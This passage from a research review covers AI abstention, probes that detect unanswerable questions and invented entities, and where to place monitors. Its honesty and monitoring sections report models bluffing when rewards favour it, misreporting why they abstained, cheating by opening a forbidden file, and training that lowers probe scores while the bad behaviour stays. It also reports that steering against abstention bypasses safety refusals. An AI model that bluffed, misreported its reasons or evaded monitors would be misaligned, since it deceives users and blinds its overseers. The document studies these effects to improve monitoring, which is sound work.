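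Training on the payphone problem also worked better than training on most alternatives. Li and Gu tried six others from their pool of unanswerable problems, chosen by how much the student and teacher disagreed at the start. Four gave an overall accuracy of 81.7% to 83.9%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem and 81.9% for the instruction without any training. The other two, where disagreement was lowest, gave almost no improvement. Li and Gu describe those two as intricate puzzles on which even the teacher hesitates. But one is the triangle problem, and the other, about redistributing gold coins, also has a definite answer as worded, so the teacher may have had good reason not to abstain.

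The method can only teach a model to do what it already does when told that it may abstain. Li and Gu note that it will not help with factual errors that the prompted model also misses, which would include a confidently misremembered award winner. Longer training on one problem also made the models decline more of the hard but answerable science questions. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, overall accuracy peaked at the fourth update and by the tenth had fallen below the level that the instruction achieved.

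### Stopping once the gap is found

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward early stopping directly. If a trace has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, its reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Suppose a model first mentions the gap in sentence 5 and correctly abstains after sentence 20. Its reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6 instead, its reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by first mentioning the gap later, but the four models in the study did not learn to do this.

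With this reward, the average trace shortened from 1,261 tokens to 591 on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points. A plain length penalty cut traces to fewer than 300 tokens but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The model therefore must learn when it can safely stop, and a length penalty alone doesn't teach that.

A third reward, given only for correct responses, also increased abstention, but the traces on unanswerable questions stayed at 1,170 tokens. Models can thus learn to abstain more often without abstaining sooner. The main benefit of stopping early in this study was reduced computation.

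A system can also stop a model early without training it. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "impossible to determine" as the model reasons. Every 250 tokens, their simplest rule divides this count by the number of tokens so far and stops the model if the result exceeds a limit. They set the limit using only traces from answerable problems, which are much easier to collect than examples of everything that can be wrong with a question. With 99 such traces, they would record the highest density each one reached and set the limit at the 95th lowest of these values. If new answerable questions resemble the old ones, the rule will wrongly stop at most 5% of them.

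Xie and colleagues used grade-school problems to set the phrase-count limit, then tested 12 reasoning models on four other sets of mathematics questions. On flawed questions, the rule stopped 49% to 75% of the traces and saved 41% to 70% of the tokens. It also stopped 3% to 6% of the traces on answerable questions. A linear probe on the activations was less reliable when the questions changed. In Qwen3-14B, the probe wrongly stopped the traces on 41% of the answerable MMLU mathematics problems, compared with 6% for the phrase count.

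Counting phrases can't help if the model writes no doubts, or if it finishes before the first check.

### Early, late and two-stage abstention

A model can judge both early and late. It can decline hopeless questions at once, draft an answer to the rest, and judge each draft before releasing it. Suppose each draft deducts 0.1 points, c is 1, and both judgements are as accurate as the available information allows. The table compares three policies on an invented mix of three kinds of question in equal numbers.

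| Kind of question | Early judgement only | Late judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft has a 0.05 chance of being right | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Half the drafts have a 0.9 chance and half a 0.1 chance | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Every draft has a 0.9 chance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | **0.23** | **0.30** | **0.33** |

Most of the gain over early judgement comes from attempting uncertain questions, and the first stage then avoids drafting answers to hopeless ones. The two stages need different thresholds. In this example, a model should release an answer only if it is more than 50% sure the answer is right. But if its drafts are a mixture of the good and bad kinds, it should start drafting whenever its overall chance of being right exceeds 20%, because it can still discard a bad draft. Training a model to apply the 50% threshold before drafting would make it abstain too early.

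CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to produce both estimates this policy needs. The early estimate is trained to predict the success rate across attempts, and the late estimate to predict whether the particular answer is correct. These separate targets seem to help. When the researchers swapped them, the late estimate's calibration error on mathematics rose from 0.022 to 0.087 in the 30-billion-parameter model, and it was also higher on all three sets of questions from other subjects. In the smaller model, the swap made little difference on mathematics.

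The method works less well for obscure facts. On SimpleQA, where both models were right only about 5% of the time, the later confidence had a calibration error of 0.30 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger one. With errors that large, a model that answered whenever its confidence reached 50% would give many wrong answers. Finlay and colleagues also evaluated only the later confidence and did not let the models abstain, so they did not test whether the early estimate is good enough to screen out questions a model has little chance of answering correctly.

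The best time to abstain also depends on the reason for abstaining. If a question lacks a necessary number, more reasoning can't supply it, so the model should stop once it has checked that the number is necessary. If a problem is merely hard, the model has to try it to find out whether it can solve it. For a half-remembered fact such as the 2010 Rosenblatt winner, drafting a name takes only a few tokens and gives the model something to check, so abstaining sooner would gain little.

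## Consequences for honesty and monitoring

If a model confidently answers an unanswerable question, the user may feel deceived on learning that a probe could have detected from the model's activations that the question was unanswerable. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the signal represents and when it appears. The timing also determines what kind of monitor could have warned the user.

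### Does the model err knowingly?

A person lies by asserting something they believe is false, and bluffs by claiming knowledge they believe they lack. The argument that a model can be dishonest by bluffing is that its activations distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, so it recognises when a question has no answer. When it answers anyway, it claims to know something it recognises it can't know. Liu and colleagues reason similarly when they say that such models err knowingly.

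A distinction in a model's activations doesn't by itself show that the model recognises that distinction. A blood test can show that a patient lacks iron without the patient believing it. Similarly, a probe can find a signal that isn't a belief. To count as a belief, the signal should at least influence what the model does, or what it says when asked directly.

*Represented but misread* (2026) describes information that models carry but fail to use, with no plausible motive for hiding it. Six families of models judged whether statements were true, including negated statements, which require combining a fact with a "not". Probes at the last prompt token could read the combined result in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. On ordinary affirmative statements, the base models' answers were close to what the probes could read. Supervised fine-tuning (further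 training on example responses) repaired the answers of two models, while probe performance stayed at its ceiling. Lying therefore seems a poor description of these models' earlier errors on negations.

A better test of honesty compares what a model says in different settings. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure and checks whether its answer contradicts its stated belief. By that standard, a model is dishonest about an unanswerable question if it says, when asked neutrally, that the question has no answer, but gives one under pressure.

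A signal too weak to change the output doesn't meet this standard. The model is more like someone who overlooks a faint doubt and might not mention it even if asked. Its answer overstates the model's certainty, which is a calibration error.

The charge of dishonesty is strongest when the model writes the problem down and then ignores it. In the physical-therapy example, Qwen3-4B noted the gap, filled it with an assumption and answered $750. It had already put its doubt into words, so it could have told the user. The final response misleads by omission if it gives only the $750, because the user can't judge the assumption without seeing it. Even so, the trace suggests a misunderstanding of the task more than an intent to deceive, since the model reasoned that such problems usually require a number.

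If the signal appears only after the answer, the model was not concealing any doubt when it wrote the answer. Its honesty then depends on whether it reports the doubt afterwards, and models rarely do so unless asked.

### When the reward pays for bluffing

Training can also create a gap between what a model represents and what it reports. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model could say "underivable" and list everything that does follow, which a program checked. A valid list earned a reward r. The model could also say "derivable" without a valid proof, which earned b whether or not it was true. If p is the share of the model's lists that pass the check, then on an underivable puzzle the honest attempt pays better than the bluff when

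p · r / b > 1

The starting model's p was 0.77, so the threshold was a reward for a valid list about 1.3 times the reward for a bluff. No run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. All runs below it ended that way, except some just under it where the model improved at the honest task in time.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before this training, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. It still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. They conclude that the models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. However, with its original cut-off, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models now did. The models' assessment may instead have shifted, with only the ordering preserved. Asking the collapsed models the same questions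 when they have nothing to gain from bluffing would help decide between these readings.

### When "I don't know" is misleading

Abstaining can also misreport what a model knows. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions with the answer "True" or "False" (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*; the current version tests models from 2026). The models averaged 79.4% accuracy. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell to 59.5%. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost as large an effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

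The researchers then removed the extra option from the questions on which the models had abstained. The models answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the question was objectively unanswerable, they attributed the abstention to the question in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

A model would score the same 66% if it knew only about a third of the answers and guessed the rest with even odds. The models also abstained mostly on questions they found harder, and when "Unknown" was available, about 91% of the answers they did give were right. Ling and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind the abstentions often preserved the right answer, because a separate language model judged that 40.6% of the traces reached it. But 37.4% reached the wrong answer, so traces that came to a definite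 conclusion were right only slightly more than half the time. Offering "Unknown" seems to have prompted the abstentions, with real doubt influencing which questions the models abstained on.

The models' explanations are harder to defend, since every question had an answer. Ling and colleagues suggest that training doesn't teach models to distinguish unanswerable problems from hard ones, because examples of abstaining look the same in both cases. The response "this cannot be determined" is therefore a sign of the model's uncertainty and only weak evidence that the question is unanswerable.

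### Where to place a monitor

Neither a confident answer nor an abstention reliably reflects the model's internal state, which is the main reason to monitor that state separately. The position where a monitor reads that state determines which errors it can find.

| Where the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it misses | Earliest warning | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Missing information, unfamiliar subjects | False memories, mistakes in later reasoning | Before the first word | Activations |
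| Commitment step | Close contests between possible answers | Wrong answers that the model strongly favours | As the answer begins | Output probabilities or activations |
| Post-answer token | Answers that the model would itself reject | Errors that the model endorses | Just after the answer | Activations, or a follow-up question about confidence |
| Reasoning trace | Gaps and contradictions found along the way | In the text, doubts that the model never writes | During the reasoning | Text of the trace, or activations |

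The earliest monitor also takes the least compute. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests probes for unanswerable questions across different domains, running each model once over the prompt without generating any text. Ni and colleagues found that such an estimate can take milliseconds.

If the model replies with a bare name, the last prompt token and the commitment step share one computation, so monitoring both may add little over monitoring one. A monitor that runs after the answer adds more. The delay hardly matters for a short answer, because the system withholds the name for only one more token, but with a long answer the system must either withhold whole paragraphs or let the user read them before the warning comes.

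Access may determine whether a monitor reads a model's activations or its reasoning trace. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface usually can't see its activations and may not see its full reasoning. On questions that are easy for the model, a monitor that reads only the trace also detects the model's decision later than one that reads the activations.

### Long answers with many claims

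One score is enough for a single answer, but a long response may contain dozens of claims. Suppose a response makes 60 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A monitor that judged the whole response would have to flag nearly every such response, and the user still wouldn't know which claim to check. A monitor that runs at the last prompt token has the further problem that the model hasn't written any of the claims yet.

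Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model writes it, to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities because these have clear boundaries, whereas a monitor usually has to wait for the end of a sentence to check a full claim. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled the entities in thousands of long responses as supported or unsupported. An invented phrase like "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits, so the training came to require a high score on only one token of each invented entity. An entity's score is its highest token score.

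On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several responses and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. Probes trained only on short answers transferred partly to long responses, with an AUROC about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long responses.

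The best probes found about 70% of invented entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. If a response contained 60 entities and 12 were invented, such a probe would catch about 8, miss 4 and raise 5 false alarms. These rates are approximate because the labels contain errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling method found 80.6% of them and flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged.

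Obeso and colleagues also made the model stop and abstain as soon as the probe's score for any token crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The method can also miss false relations between real things. For example, if a model says that a real researcher won the Rosenblatt award when they never did, the response is false but contains no invented entity.

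Probes trained on one model did nearly as well on text from another, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04. An outsider could therefore run a closed model's response through an open model and read the probe there, which would take an extra pass. The result also suggests that these probes mostly detect claims that would be uncertain for many models, and pick up only a little of the writing model's own knowledge.

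Later work has tried to improve both the detector and what the system does when the detector flags a claim. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better token-level detection. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use one probe to find where a claim begins and ends and another to judge it. If the second probe flags the claim, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct it.

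Prasad and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B to make better corrections. When the best of 32 proposed corrections was inserted each time, hallucinations fell by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 13 came from the corrections themselves, 10 from a change in the model's unaided writing, and 35 from the model making fewer errors in the rest of a response once it contained corrections. This is a good argument for live monitoring, since a check at the end would come too late to prevent those later errors. The monitor caught only 56% of the hallucinations, though 85% of its alarms were correct. The same AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the training data and judged the results, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both.

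### Steering abstention and safety

A system could also respond to an alarm by steering the model towards abstention, or steer it the other way if it declines too often. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They derived a single direction from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics or false premises. When they added it to the activations of three models, the models abstained on 88% to 93% of the trivia questions they had otherwise answered.

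Making a model abstain more doesn't necessarily make it more honest, since some of these abstentions came with false statements. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama 3.1 responded that there was no record of such a person, although Cleopatra had children with both. Liu and colleagues' intervention had a milder version of this problem, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstaining on 73.9% of unanswerable problems but giving the right reason on only 61.9%.

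Steering against abstention had a more serious side effect. All three models answered most of the harmful requests they would normally decline, even though Lim and colleagues had built the steering direction from harmless questions alone. Steering by the same amount in a random direction had almost no such effect.

The abstention direction had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.68 with the safety refusal direction, well above what Du and Hu found with a different method. But the cosine is a poor guide to the risk that steering against abstention will also affect safety refusals. When Lim and colleagues removed the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with safety refusal, this side effect weakened substantially in two models but not detectably in Llama. Developers who steer a model to reduce needless abstention should therefore retest its safety refusals, even if the cosine is low.

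### When training rewards the probe's score

A developer might go further and train a model to avoid whatever the probe flags. Let s(y) be the probe's score for response y, and π(y) the probability that the model writes it. The average score is the sum of π(y) · s(y), and a small training step changes it by

Σ (change in π(y)) · s(y) + Σ π(y) · (change in s(y))

The first sum is the improvement the developer wants, with the model writing flagged responses less often. The second comes from shifts in the activations, which lower a response's score even if its text stays the same. Suppose a model writes a bad response with a score of 2 half the time and a good one with a score of 0 otherwise, so the average is 1. Training can lower the average to 0.2 by making the bad response appear only 10% of the time. It can also do so by lowering the bad response's score to 0.4, but then the model behaves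 as badly as before and the probe no longer shows it.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the second route. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, played an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Penalising the probe's score nearly eliminated the cheating in both cases. The original probe's accuracy, averaged over forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, when the second route was open, but stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 when it was closed. A newly fitted linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 in every version.

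Behaviour doesn't always improve when training can use both routes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, models trained against fixed probes for harmfulness drove the training penalty to zero but kept much of their harmful behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports much better results when the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed. With updated probes for dishonesty, Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Fresh linear probes still detected dishonesty afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not lower its scores by shifting its own activations.

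When a probe fails after training, the information may still be there. Fel and colleagues propose checks at five levels: reuse the old probe, fit a new linear one, fit a more flexible one, read another layer, or use a separate model. In one of their experiments on images, they applied a method for erasing information about the background. A new linear probe then had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

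Training can make a probe's cut-off useless even if it never uses the probe, as happened in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models. Developers therefore need to recheck a monitor after each round of training, using labelled examples kept out of that training. Such examples are easy to collect for trivia but much harder to get for claims that nobody can readily check, where a monitor would be most useful.
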